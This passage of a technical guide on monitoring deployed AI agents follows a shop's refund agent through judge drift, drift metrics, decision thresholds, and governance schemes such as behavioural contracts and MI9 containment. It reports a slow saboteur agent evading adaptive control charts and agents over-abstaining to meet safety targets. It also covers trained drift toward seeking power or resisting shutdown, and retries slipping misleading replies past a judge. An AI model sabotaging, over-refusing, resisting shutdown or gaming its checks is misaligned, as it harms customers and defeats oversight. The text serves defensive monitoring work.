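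Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured this variation with a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same unchanged model. On one set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The smallest drift that a test will detect 80 per cent of the time is 2.8 times the standard error of the comparison, which for these questions was roughly 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and its settings. Halving the smallest detectable drift would take four times as many questions. Adding more wordings of the existing questions is a poor substitute, because answers to different wordings of the same question tend to be correlated. Running the same model on different servers could also change the result by up to 3 points, and a customer of a hosted model can't control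 which server replies.

### When the judge changes

Suppose an update lowers the specificity of the shop's judge from 99 to 98.5 per cent, while its sensitivity stays at 90 per cent and one reply in 1,000 is still misleading. The judge now flags more sound replies:

`flag rate = 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.015 × 0.999 = 1.59%`

The rate was 1.09 per cent before, so the chart shows a rise of nearly half. Using the Rogan-Gladen correction with the old specificity makes the mistake look more precise without removing it:

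`reported failure rate = (0.0159 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.66%`

The true rate is still 0.1 per cent. A change in the judge can also hide a real decline in the model. If the judge's specificity improved to 99.5 per cent while the failure rate rose to 0.66 per cent, the flag rate would remain at 1.09 per cent.

Regrading the fixed set of labelled replies, or anchors, can reveal both problems. Among 1,000 sound replies, the fall in specificity would raise the expected number of false flags from 10 to 15. If the shop used a new sample of 1,000 each week, an unchanged judge would produce 15 or more false flags about one week in twelve. Regrading the same replies removes the variation from sampling and leaves only the judge's own inconsistency. The set also needs misleading replies to show changes in sensitivity.

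In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) ran two betting tests of the kind described earlier side by side. The live test checked whether the quality of new items had fallen, and the anchor test checked whether the judge's scores on the anchors had moved away from the human labels. The product can't affect the anchors, so an alarm from the anchor test points to the judge. If both tests raised an alarm, Li's rule was to attribute the drift to the judge unless the anchor alarm came more than a set number of items, called the guard window, after the live one.

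Li tested the rule on assistant replies and on summaries, in simulated streams of 1,200 items with a change after the first 300. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge made most scores slightly more lenient. With 200 anchors and one regrading for every five live items, the monitor detected the replacement in all 60 runs on the replies and in 50 of 60 on the summaries. It never attributed the change to the product, partly because the live test checked only for falls in measured quality, which a more lenient judge can't cause.

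A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test, since it lowered the live scores too. With a guard window of 300 items, the rule returned "judge" as its verdict in 110 of 120 runs on the replies and in all 120 on the summaries. The product had also become worse in half of those runs, but Li still counted "judge" as correct because a changed judge makes the live alarm unreliable. The verdict therefore doesn't rule out a decline in the agent, and the shop would have to recalibrate the judge and grade the recent replies again.

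Using too few anchors can lead to a wrong diagnosis, which can be worse than a slow alarm. With 50 anchors, one regrading for every 20 live items and a short guard window, the rule attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed. A team that trusted it would have rolled back a working agent. The common practice of rerunning a significance test on recent anchor scores after every observation raised false alarms in 75 per cent of the reply streams in which nothing had changed, for the reason given earlier.

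An operator who deliberately replaces a judge needs to compare how the old and new judges rank the same items, as well as their average scores. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of several models score the same research proposals. If the scores all move in one direction and the proposals stay in the same order, the operator can convert between the scales. If the order changes, no conversion will restore it, and the operator has to rescore the old items or keep the old judge. A judge that no longer separates good from bad shouldn't be used. After an update from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2, the judge gave 93 per cent of 300 proposals the same score, although it still wrote comments specific to each one.

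Zhang and Yang propose making about 200 calls on labelled items to find out which of these has happened. They set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, then tried them on a switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The check showed that the new judge was stricter and that its scores needed converting. On a larger set, the two versions had put 33 per cent of proposals on opposite sides of the cut-off, and conversion reduced this to 19 per cent. Even after conversion, a shop that kept its old pass mark would see many verdicts change for reasons unrelated to its agent.

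Anchors can't detect every loss of accuracy. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" to mean that a fixed judge agrees less with people because the cases it grades have changed. If the shop starts selling gift vouchers, its judge may misgrade replies about them while still grading the old anchors correctly. People therefore have to label some current replies too.

A judge with constant errors is still useful for comparisons. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel if they are the same before and after a change. For a rate of pass-or-fail verdicts, subtracting the flag-rate equation for March from the one for May gives:

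`change in flag rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × change in failure rate`

The false flags cancel out, but the judge's errors also shrink the difference. With the shop's judge, a real rise of 1 point appears as a rise of 0.89 points. This all assumes that the error rates stay the same, and Fiedler's biology tests showed how much they can differ when one judge grades two models.

### When the facts change

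Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated a group of agents that answered 50 questions and exchanged information. Forty questions had permanent answers, while the correct answers to the other ten changed over time, like the weather or a share price. Agents that never replaced an answer remained almost perfect on the permanent questions but fell to about 20 per cent on the others, roughly what guessing would achieve. Their behaviour soon stopped changing, so a chart of it would have looked reassuring despite the wrong answers.

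The shop's refund window creates the same problem. After the shop shortened it from 30 days to 14, the agent's replies to the fixed prompts still match the old ones, and the judge will pass them if its rubric contains the old policy. The human labels are also out of date. Li acknowledges that when the standard behind the anchors changes, they lose their meaning until someone refreshes them.

A suitable test is to list the deadlines, prices and delivery times that the shop's agent states and have code check them daily against the current policy and the courier's timetable. The shop can also record which version of the policy each label assumes, so that it knows which labels to review when the policy changes.

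### When one overall score misses the shift

Even with fixed prompts, the shop can miss a change if it adds all the results together. Kaplan studied dispositions, which are a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting that its operator may switch it off. He deliberately caused drift by training Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, on subtly harmful medical advice, then asked it questions unrelated to medicine.

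A first run covered seven dispositions with 47 questions. The overall share of acceptable answers fell by 2.6 points, with a 95 per cent interval from a fall of 8.2 to a rise of 2.4, so the overall score was not good evidence of a change. But on the self-interest questions, which tested whether the model declined resources and influence beyond what its task needed, the share fell by about 18 points. Picking the worst of seven results exaggerates the effect, so Kaplan wrote new questions and repeated the test. This time the fall was 12 points, with an interval from 8 to 17.

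The harness settings also mattered a great deal. Kaplan compared models trained on various mixtures of harmful and correct advice with one trained only on correct advice. When 75 per cent of the advice was harmful and the model could reason before answering, it scored 1.2 points lower for self-interest than the model trained only on correct advice, a difference that could easily be chance. With reasoning switched off, it scored 30 points lower. If an operator switched reasoning off to save money but still ran its test prompts with reasoning on, the tests would miss most of the drift that customers could encounter.

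Live monitoring has the same weakness. In Li's simulations, a mild fall in quality on one topic and one criterion never set off a monitor that pooled all topics, even when the better judge graded 30 per cent of the items. A monitor that kept a separate total for each topic could detect it. Chishti and colleagues found a similar pattern on a small scale with coding prompts, with stable results for login and database code but many changes in tasks that required an exact output format.

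Splitting the results by type of request leaves less data for each chart and adds false alarms, so a shop with 20 types might chart refunds and safety advice separately and pool the rest.

### Why distance doesn't show harm

Monitoring software often summarises a change as a distance between two distributions, one for the baseline and one for the present. A common choice is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let *P* be the old distribution, *Q* the new one and *M* their average. The divergence is:

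`JSD(P, Q) = ½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M)`

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the sum of *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) over all categories, where *p* is a category's share in the first distribution and *m* is its share in the average. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no category in common.

In March the agent granted 60 per cent of refund requests and refused 40 per cent, and in May the figures were 72 and 28. The average is 66 and 34. For March, the sum is 0.60 × log₂(0.60/0.66) + 0.40 × log₂(0.40/0.34), or 0.0113. The same calculation for May gives 0.0120, so the divergence is about 0.012. Two other changes show how little this number reveals about harm:

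| Change in the agent's replies | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|
| Share of refunds granted rises from 60% to 72% | 0.012 |
| Share of misleading replies rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.003 |
| Share of replies that open with "Hi" instead of "Hello" rises from 50% to 90% | 0.147 |

The change of greeting produces a divergence almost 50 times as large as a tenfold rise in misleading replies does. The divergence is also the same whether a change is a rise or the reverse fall. If misleading replies fell from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, it would again be 0.003.

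Chance alone also produces some distance. Two ordinary weeks of 350 refund requests differ by about 0.001 on average, so 0.012 is a clear change. If the shop sorted the same number of replies into 50 equally common categories, two ordinary weeks would differ by roughly 0.05. To choose a sensible threshold, an operator first needs to compare periods in which nothing changed.

Measuring how far a model has moved internally doesn't show whether the change matters. Kaplan also tracked how far training moved the model's internal activity in a direction associated with seeking power. Training on correct medical advice moved it about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, but didn't make the model's answers about self-interest any worse. Only the comparison between harmful and correct advice showed how much of the change mattered.

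### Alarms that wait for harm

Operators can instead ignore distance and raise an alarm only when the failure rate has risen by more than they are willing to accept. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) developed such a test in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They call a shift benign if the model's risk, its average loss on a chosen measure of error, falls, or rises only slightly. For example, if the share of one class falls from 70 to 30 per cent, the distance is large, but a model that separates the two classes well may keep doing so and not need retraining.

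Their test calculates an upper bound on the baseline risk and a lower bound on the risk since deployment. It signals when:

`lower bound on current risk > upper bound on baseline risk + tolerance`

As with the betting tests, the limit on false alarms holds however often the operator checks. Suppose people read 1,000 replies in March and found 20 misleading, which gives a rate of 2 per cent and an upper bound of about 3 per cent. If the shop tolerates a rise of 1 point, the alarm sounds only when the lower bound on the current rate passes 4 per cent. A lasting rise from 2 to 3.5 per cent would probably never trigger it, even though that exceeds the tolerance. Labelling more replies in March would lower the upper bound, and with it the threshold for the alarm.

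The test can also be slow to detect a late change in risk, because it may average over the whole time since deployment. If 2 per cent of replies were misleading for the first 100 days and 8 per cent after that, the average would not reach 4 per cent until day 150. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step, much like giving the gambler a new dollar each day, and signalling when any of the tests does.

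A harder problem is that the test needs true outcomes, so the shop would have to pay people to read replies. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few human labels with many from a judge model. In the simplest version, the estimate is the percentage of unlabelled replies that the judge flags, plus a correction from a small sample that people also label. The correction is the percentage people flag in that sample minus the percentage the judge flags. If the judge flags 6 per cent of the new, unlabelled replies and 7 per cent of the sample, and people find 4 per cent of the sample misleading, the estimate is 6 + (4 − 7), or 3 per cent.

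People label new replies in every round, so the judge's errors cancel on average even if the judge has changed since the last round. A worse judge makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. The method suits the shop as long as the shop keeps paying for the labels.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tries to estimate, without labels collected after deployment, when the model's errors have become worse. The estimates depend on the model's mistakes remaining recognisable, which is hard to check without labels.

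*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, November 2026) found that signs of quality that need no labels can be misleading. The tests used 100-turn conversations in which models had to track budgets, stock and similar records. With the full conversation in its context, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 61 per cent in the first five turns to 9 per cent after turn 20. Yet its reasoning became only slightly less coherent, and its repeated answers to the same question became more alike. This can happen when a model settles on a wrong stock figure and reasons consistently from it.

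The full conversations gave the detectors no healthy baseline, because accuracy began to fall at once. Şenol therefore ran a second version in which the model saw a correct summary of the records at each turn and the questions became harder at planned points. He developed detection rules on GPT-4o mini and applied them unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B:

| Rule | Model | Alarms when questions became harder | Alarms when difficulty stayed the same |
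|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on accuracy, alarm within 33 turns | Llama-3 70B | 6 of 18 conversations | – |
| CUSUM on accuracy, alarm within 33 turns | Gemma 3 12B | 1 of 18 | – |
| Threshold on coherence | Llama-3 70B | 11 of 18 | 6 of 12 |
| Threshold on coherence | Gemma 3 12B | 16 of 18 | 3 of 12 |

On Llama, the coherence rule was almost as likely to raise an alarm when nothing had changed as when something had. The samples are small and the models are old, but even if the exact figures are off, an operator who replaces the agent's model can't assume that the old alarm thresholds still work.

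Short records also make drift harder to detect. In Şenol's simulations, a detector monitoring one conversation needed accuracy to fall by about 50 points before it caught the change 80 per cent of the time. With 18 conversations pooled, a fall of 10 points was enough. The shop should therefore pool many conversations about the same kind of request, which gives it more data without mixing refunds with parcel tracking.

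### Fixed and adaptive baselines

The shop could compare each week with March for as long as the agent is in service, or with the few weeks before it. If the agent learns from its work, or the shop keeps improving its prompt, the agent's behavior will change for good reasons, and the fixed March baseline will eventually signal drift every week. An adaptive baseline, drawn from recent weeks, avoids this by changing with the agent, but for the same reason it can miss a slow decline.

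Helm and colleagues showed both problems in their simulation. With limits fixed in an early period, the chart repeatedly signalled as the agents learned new answers from one another. Basing the limits on the latest 200 steps stopped most of these false alarms. When one agent abruptly began to sabotage the others with useless answers, the chart with these moving limits signalled clearly. But when the sabotage built up over 800 steps, the results stayed largely within the limits, even as the other agents' accuracy slowly declined and settled at a lower level.

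They also prove that a sufficiently slow saboteur can do up to some maximum amount of damage without being detected by any adaptive chart of this kind. They conjecture, but don't prove, that every monitor must either flag some legitimate learning or miss some slow harm. A test based on human labels of harm can ignore harmless learning, though its baseline for the failure rate can also creep upwards.

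This can happen in the shop without a saboteur. Suppose the share of refunds granted rises by half a point a week. Each week's figure would average only 1.25 points above the mean of the previous four, well within the usual chance variation of 2.6 points, but after a year the share would have risen by 26 points. A chart with limits fixed around March's 60 per cent would probably signal by about the sixteenth week, when the rise reached three standard deviations.

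The shop can run both charts, the adaptive one to detect sudden changes and the fixed one to detect slow ones. When the fixed chart signals, someone reads a sample of refunds and decides whether the new level is acceptable. If it is, the shop can adopt it as the new baseline and record who approved it and why. If the shop resets the baseline after every signal without reading the refunds, the fixed chart becomes a slower version of the adaptive one.

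## Assigning evidence to action

When one of the shop's monitors raises an alarm, someone has to decide whether to read a transcript, hold a reply, switch off refunds or do nothing. Each choice can be a mistake. Holding a sound reply makes a customer wait needlessly, and sending a misleading one can make her miss a refund. The right choice depends on how likely the problem is to be real and how much harm each mistake would do.

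### A threshold for acting

Let *p* be the probability that the problem is real. Let *B* be the benefit of acting if it is real and *C* the cost of acting if it isn't, both compared with doing nothing. Acting is worthwhile on average if:

`p × B > (1 − p) × C`

Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

`p > C / (C + B)`

A flag from the shop's judge is right only about 8 per cent of the time because misleading replies are rare. Suppose that holding a sound reply for an hour loses the shop 1 unit of goodwill and that holding a misleading one saves 19. Holding a flagged reply is then worthwhile if the chance that the flag is right exceeds 1/(1 + 19), or 5 per cent, so the shop should hold it.

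Suppose that a similar judge looks for refund fraud in customers' messages, and that its flags are also right 8 per cent of the time. Suspending an honest customer's account costs 9 units, while suspending a fraudster's saves only 1, because the $100 limit already keeps the losses small. The threshold for suspending an account is therefore 9/(9 + 1), or 90 per cent, far above the 8 per cent probability that a flag is right.

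In 100,000 cases, each judge raises about 90 correct flags and 999 false ones. Holding every flagged reply gains 90 × 19 − 999 × 1, or 711 units. Suspending every flagged account loses 999 × 9 − 90 × 1, or 8,901 units.

Only the ratio of *B* to *C* matters, and holding a flagged reply is worthwhile if that ratio is above about 11. The example exceeds this threshold by only a small margin. If one reply in 2,000 were misleading instead of one in 1,000, only 4.3 per cent of flags would be right, and holding them would no longer be worthwhile. The burden of holding replies also depends on how many are held. At three minutes each, 1,089 replies take 54 hours to read, and if the reviewers fall behind, customers wait for days instead of an hour.

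A flag that is too weak to justify a suspension can still justify an investigation. The shop needs odds of 9 to 1 before it suspends an account, and a flag gives odds of about 1 to 11, so the investigation has to raise the odds about a hundredfold. An investigator who confirms 95 per cent of real frauds can do that only if they wrongly confirm fraud for fewer than 1 per cent of the honest customers they investigate.

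The formula applies only when acting on a real problem does some good. If the remedy is worse than the problem, *B* is negative and the shop shouldn't act, even when it is certain the problem is real.

### Agent Behavioral Contracts

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) sets out a formal scheme for responding to an agent's failures. A contract lists the conditions that must hold before the agent starts, the constraints on its states and actions, and the steps for recovering from a violation. Each constraint is either hard or soft. Breaking a hard constraint, such as a spending limit, even once breaches the contract. The agent may break a soft constraint, such as a professional tone, if it recovers within *k* steps.

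Let *C*hard(*t*) and *C*soft(*t*) be the shares of hard and soft constraints that the agent meets at step *t*. Given valid starting conditions, the agent satisfies the contract if both of these hold over a whole session:

`P[C_hard(t) = 1 at every step t] ≥ p`

`P[whenever C_soft(t) < 1 − δ, C_soft returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps] ≥ p`

Here *p* is the reliability the operator requires, and δ is the share of soft constraints the agent may break without having to recover.

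Suppose the shop writes ten soft constraints and sets δ to 0.1 and *k* to 2. If the agent breaks two constraints at once, it has two steps to correct at least one of them. If it breaks only one, *C*soft is 0.9 and the agent doesn't have to correct anything. The agent could therefore mislead the customer in every reply and still satisfy the contract, as long as it met the other nine constraints. To prevent this, the shop would have to set δ to zero or make the constraint on misleading advice a hard one.

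The contract also gives drift a score between 0 and 1:

`D(t) = w_c × share of constraints broken + w_d × divergence of recent actions from the reference`

Bhardwaj and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence and give it a default weight of 0.4, compared with 0.6 for broken constraints. The operator sets two thresholds, monitoring the agent more often above the lower one and intervening above the higher one.

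Adding the two parts of the score can hide drift that matters to the shop. The rise in refunds granted from 60 to 72 per cent over eight weeks had a divergence of 0.012, which adds about 0.005 to the score. A single reply that breaks one of twelve equally weighted constraints adds 0.05, about ten times as much.

Bhardwaj first tested the software on 200 synthetic records with known violations. The software found all of them, which shows that the code follows the definitions. Bhardwaj then ran 1,980 live sessions in which up to seven models gave financial advice. GPT-4o mini judged all twelve constraints, both hard and soft, and the software logged hard violations without trying to repair them. The reported hard violations were therefore judged failures, and the sessions can't show how well the scheme blocks forbidden actions.

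The main comparison is also hard to interpret. Agents with a contract met 83 per cent of the soft constraints, while agents without one met 98 per cent. Bhardwaj argues that the contract made hidden violations visible. But the same evaluator scored both groups, so the lower score would suggest that the agents with contracts behaved worse.

### Drift as a reason for scrutiny

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework for controlling agents while they run. It treats drift as a risk factor rather than a violation in itself. The framework compares an agent's behaviour with a baseline for the same goal, so that a new assignment doesn't look like drift. If drift persists, the operator may monitor the agent more closely, review its permissions or bring in a person.

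Scrutiny can include containment. In one of their examples, a trading agent keeps the same goal but starts taking positions of unusual sizes, and the system limits their size until a person has reviewed the change. For the refund agent, a similar step would be lowering its limit from $100 to $50 while someone reads a sample of refunds.

MI9 has four levels of containment. At the first, the agent keeps working under closer monitoring, and a person checks its riskiest decisions. At the second, it may finish its current task but not plan new ones. At the third, the system can take away some of the agent's tools, and at the fourth, it can move the agent to a simulated environment where its actions have no outside effect. Wang and colleagues prefer these steps to an abrupt stop, which could leave a trading agent's positions unprotected. Stopping the refund agent after it has cancelled an order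 but before it has issued the refund could leave a customer with neither the goods nor the money.

The strength of the response depends partly on a risk index, which scores twelve capabilities from 0 to 3, including planning, memory and authority to make decisions, and averages the scores. The index doesn't measure how much harm a mistake could do, so an agent that advises on gas heaters could get the same score as one that recommends lampshades.

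Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios, using Gemini models to write the scenarios, generate the logs and judge the results. MI9 detected 99.8 per cent of the violations but blocked only 58 per cent of the attempts. The researchers didn't compare different responses to drift, so the test can't show whether scrutiny works better than an immediate stop.

### Sending a finding to the part that failed

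Song's method, Agentic Behavior Engineering, requires a run to pass both coded checks and a graded rubric. A run with a $60 refund would therefore fail if the agent misled the customer about it, and a run with an unapproved $140 payment would fail even if the agent explained the payment perfectly clearly.

An unclear verdict counts as a failure under a safety rule but not under a quality rule (see the section on model judges). Bhardwaj and colleagues leave actions without a verdict out of their reliability figures, because counting them either way would distort the result. The shop can use both approaches by refusing to pay while the limit check gives no verdict and leaving the case out when it calculates how often the agent breaks the limit.

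Song then asks which part of the system has to change. If the contract and the tests both covered the situation, the fault is in the implementation or its data. If the contract covered it but no test did, the team adds a test. If the contract was ambiguous or silent, its owner has to clarify it. If there is too little evidence to decide, the case stays open.

For example, a program had to find 600 kilowatts of capacity across two data centres, but the record for one was missing and the other had 400 kilowatts. The program treated the missing record as zero and reported a shortage of 200 kilowatts. A language model summarising that output would probably have stated the shortage as fact. In the shop, a failed order lookup might reach the agent as "no order found", and the agent would refuse a valid refund. A judge might flag the refusal, but rewriting the agent's prompt wouldn't repair the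 lookup.

Song ran only three cases of the capacity example, without a language model. A second example, about product reviews, uses invented figures. The method is a plausible way to organise the work, but its effect on a deployed agent has not yet been measured.

### Hard and soft controls

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposed another division, into hard and soft controls. Breaking a hard rule blocks the action or refers it to a person. Breaking a soft rule produces a warning, which the system can assess in context before it allows the action or refers it. The paper's examples include a hard rule that refers payments above a set amount and a soft rule that flags trades in high-risk shares.

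A hard control can use a model's judgment as well as code. For destructive computer commands, code looks for a suspicious command and a language model then assesses it, but the control is still hard. Cheng and colleagues record separately how to evaluate a rule and what to do when the agent breaks it. The shop could likewise make the hold mandatory when a model judge finds a problem in gas safety advice.

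| Scheme | Rule violation | Judged shortfall | Drift | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhardwaj | Breach if hard, recovery if soft | Same as for a rule violation | Score that leads to monitoring, then intervention | 200 synthetic records and 1,980 live sessions |
| Wang and colleagues | Containment according to the pattern and the agent's risk tier | No separate response | Scrutiny, sometimes with tighter limits | 1,033 scenarios written and judged by models |
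| Song | Run fails, with no tolerance for prohibited actions | Run fails, and the finding goes to the part at fault | Experts examine clusters of unfamiliar cases | Three cases without a language model |
| Cheng and colleagues | Block or referral if hard, warning if soft | A model can help to apply either type of rule | No separate response | None |

None of these tests compared a scheme that responds to the kind of evidence with one that responds to the stakes.

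### The dispute over automatic recovery

Bhardwaj gives an example of how much recovery could help. An agent has a 99 per cent chance of complying with its contract at each of 100 steps. The chance that it never breaks a constraint is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6 per cent. If recovery repairs 95 per cent of violations in time, the chance that none goes unrepaired is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 95 per cent. Bhardwaj argues that tolerating repaired violations makes contracts usable with systems whose behaviour varies by chance.

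The benefit depends on how often the repair works. In live sessions of twelve turns, prompting the model again succeeded every time for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but only half the time for Llama 3.3 70B and 17 per cent of the time for Mistral Large 3. With a 17 per cent success rate, the agent in the example would get through 100 steps without an unrepaired violation about 43 per cent of the time, little better than with no recovery.

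In another of Bhardwaj's tests, switching recovery off lowered a composite reliability index by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the index includes recovery itself, and the number of soft violations didn't change for any of the four models. For GPT-5.2, it was 6.07 a session either way. The monitor scores replies before repairing them, which may explain why the counts didn't change, but also means the test gives no direct evidence that recovery improved the final replies.

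In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) object to recovery on security grounds. They argue that a system may tighten its own limits but must never loosen them, because an attacker could trigger recovery repeatedly until the limits no longer offered protection. In their view, when a contract fails, the system should stop, log the failure and notify a person, who can later approve a wrongly blocked action but cannot recall leaked data.

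The two sides partly mean different things by recovery. Marín and Chaudhary mean relaxing a threshold after a violation. Bhardwaj describes steps ranging from prompting the model again to reducing its autonomy, calling a person and ending the session, none of which relaxes a threshold. An agent that rewrites its reply and submits it to the same check doesn't break the critics' rule.

Retries can still weaken a model judge's check, even if the threshold stays the same. The shop's judge passes 10 per cent of misleading replies. If the agent keeps producing misleading versions and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that one gets through is 19 per cent with one retry and 41 per cent with four. A coded refund limit rejects an unapproved payment of $140 every time, however often the agent retries. The shop can therefore allow several retries after a coded check, but after a judge's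 flag it should allow one at most and then send the reply to a person.

In Bhardwaj's main test, agents with contracts averaged about one soft violation per turn, so stopping at every failed contract would have ended most sessions almost immediately.

Excessive restriction can also be hard to undo. The trading agent in the MI9 example could lose money if it is stopped abruptly. Marín and Chaudhary describe a system whose adaptive thresholds block one minority group more and more often. Their automatic control can slow the growth of this disparity by tightening other settings, but it can't relax the thresholds that caused it. They acknowledge that correcting such restrictions takes a person or a slower process that learns new thresholds from accumulated evidence. That process is automatic, so even their design doesn't leave all loosening to people. They support their argument with worked examples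 but have not tested the system.

The objection is strongest where a system can change the standard by which it is judged. A system that automatically adopted a new baseline after each drift alarm would be changing its own standard. Song similarly forbids a program that improves an agent from altering the criteria for accepting the program's changes. The shop can let its agent retry within fixed limits but allow only a person to raise a limit or approve a new baseline.

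### Block, review, recalibrate

The simplest assignment is to block rule violations, send judged failures for review, and recalibrate the agent or its baseline after drift. This works well in ordinary cases because code can stop an unapproved payment before any money moves, a person can correct a doubtful flag, and slow drift usually leaves time to find the cause.

Suppose a customer asks for a $101 refund on a Saturday, $1 over the limit, and no manager is available until Monday. The breach is certain, but blocking the payment makes her wait two days to protect the shop from a $1 excess. If the delay does more harm than the excess, *B* is negative and blocking is the wrong response. The agent shouldn't make this decision itself, because it might then find reasons to pay $140. A person could raise the limit slightly or allow a small margin at weekends.

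Even when a verdict is certain, it can come too late to block the action. Xiao and colleagues can check a rule about a tool call before the call runs, but a rule about its result only once the result exists. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that withholding a result doesn't undo the action that produced it. If the shop learns of an overpayment from the payment service's receipt, it has to recover the money and find out why no earlier check stopped the payment.

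A judged failure can have catastrophic consequences. For example, the judge might flag a reply that tells a customer to relight a gas heater after she has smelled gas. If preventing the harm would do 999 times as much good as a needless delay would do harm, the threshold for acting is 0.1 per cent, far below the 8 per cent chance that the flag is right. The shop should hold the reply without waiting for a review. If the reply has already gone out, someone should call the customer immediately.

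At even higher stakes, the judge is of little use in deciding which replies to hold. About one in 9,900 of the replies it passes is misleading. If a misleading reply would do more than about 9,900 times as much harm as a delay, the shop should also hold all the replies it passes. That means having a qualified person approve all advice on gas safety or not letting the agent give any.

Drift can also require an immediate stop. The shop normally receives about two refund requests an hour. One evening the agent starts paying 60 refunds an hour, averaging $90 each, mostly to accounts opened that day. Each payment is within the limit and looks reasonable on its own. The rise could be due to a product recall or organised fraud.

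Suppose that pausing payments for four hours costs the shop $500. If the requests are fraudulent, the pause prevents $21,600 in payments, a net saving of $21,100. Pausing is therefore worthwhile if the probability of fraud exceeds 500/(500 + 21,100), or 2.3 per cent. The shop should stop the payments at once and continue to accept requests while it investigates. Recalibrating the baseline would silence the alarm and let the losses continue.

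The slower rise in refunds, from 60 to 72 per cent, is less urgent. It means about 42 more refunds a week, which would cost about $2,500 if they averaged $60. Waiting a few days for a diagnosis would cost relatively little, while a hasty correction could leave customers with faulty kettles without refunds or, as Deming's funnel showed, add variation to a process that had not changed.

In all these cases, the kind of evidence helps the shop estimate *p* and shows whether there is a single action to stop. It doesn't supply *B* or *C*, which the shop has to work out in advance for each feature because nobody can do so in the fraction of a second before a payment.

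### Error budgets and accumulated evidence

Many failures are too small to justify a response on their own but matter if they become common. An error budget is the number of such failures the shop will accept in a given period. Engineers who run large online services use error budgets to decide when to stop adding features and work on reliability instead.

Suppose the shop sends 100,000 replies a month and wants no more than 0.2 per cent of them to be misleading. Its budget is 200 misleading replies a month. At the usual rate of one in 1,000, it uses half the budget. If the rate rises to four in 1,000, the budget runs out after 15 days. The shop then stops releasing new features and changes the agent only to fix the problem.

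The shop shouldn't count every flag against the budget. With 1,089 flags a month, the budget would run out in less than six days even though the agent was well within its target. If people read all the flagged replies and confirm that 90 are misleading, the shop can divide 90 by the judge's sensitivity of 0.9 to estimate that 100 replies were misleading in total. With the sensitivity measured on 100 known failures, the margin of error is about 22 replies either way. This is far more precise than the correction based on the raw flag rate, because the people reading the flags remove the false ones. The estimate depends on the judge still catching 90 per cent of failures.

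Song sets separate budgets for prohibited actions and for avoidable abstentions, where the agent refuses or refers a request it could have handled. The budget for prohibited actions is zero. The budget for abstentions prevents an agent from meeting its safety target by passing every difficult customer to a person. An overall success rate can hide the fact that an agent has improved on one of these measures by getting worse on the other. In Song's invented example, a new prompt raises the overall pass rate from 91.0 to 93.5 per cent but also makes the agent publish personal data in three of the 20 cases that test for it, so the zero budget rules out its release.

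Repeated evidence of one kind can become evidence of another. One blocked payment of $140 is a rule violation that the check has already stopped. If the check normally blocks five payments a week and then blocks 15, chance alone would produce 15 or more blocks in only about one week in 4,400. This is drift in the rate of attempted violations, and the shop should look for a change in the agent, the customers or the rule. Most of the blocks might be mistakes, as they were for the baggage gate that Reddy and colleagues audited.

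Flags can accumulate in the same way. Suppose the judge flags 12 of 200 replies about spare parts when its usual rate would produce about two. Each flag is weak evidence on its own, but at the usual rate the chance of so many is about three in a million. Reading the 12 transcripts should show whether the agent is giving bad advice about spare parts or the judge is wrongly flagging replies on that topic.

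Once people confirm the pattern, they may be able to write a rule for it, such as the earlier one about stating refund deadlines. Code can then catch the next such failure as a rule violation before the reply goes out. Song also adds each confirmed failure to the permanent test set, so that the tests catch it if a later change to the prompt brings it back. Drift can also lead to a rule. For example, after the evening of suspicious refunds, the shop could set an hourly limit on total payments.

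### An assignment for the refund agent

The shop needs to decide in advance how it will judge whether a correction succeeded, because a week without failures may be weak evidence that it did. If the agent attempts a forbidden payment in 2 per cent of over-limit requests, 20 tests in a row will be clean about two times in three even if nobody has fixed anything. After 300 clean tests, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the rate is about 1 per cent. For misleading advice, 20 successful reruns of one request are compatible with a success rate as low as 86 per cent, so the shop should also test similar requests.

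| Evidence | Containment | Diagnosis | Correction | Condition for closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes a $140 refund without approval | Block the payment and pass the request to a manager | Read the session, repeat the request in tests and check the rule for missing exceptions | Show the approval status beside each order, or have a person amend the rule | 300 over-limit test requests lead to no forbidden attempt, or the amended rule gives the right verdict on past cases |
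| An unapproved $140 refund has gone out | Switch off refunds and try to recover the money | Find out how the payment avoided the check | Send every payment through the check | The check blocks a test payment on every route |
| The judge flags advice that could cost a customer money | Hold the reply, or contact the customer if it has gone out | Have a person read it and, if it is misleading, rerun the request 20 times | Add a coded rule, or change the prompt if the failure repeats | The reviewer finds the reply sound, or the corrected agent passes the reruns, similar requests and old tests |
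| The judge flags advice about a gas leak | Hold all replies on gas safety and call the customer if one has gone out | Have a qualified person read the reply immediately | Use approved wording or stop the agent from advising on gas | A qualified person approves the new arrangement, and tests show that the agent keeps to it |
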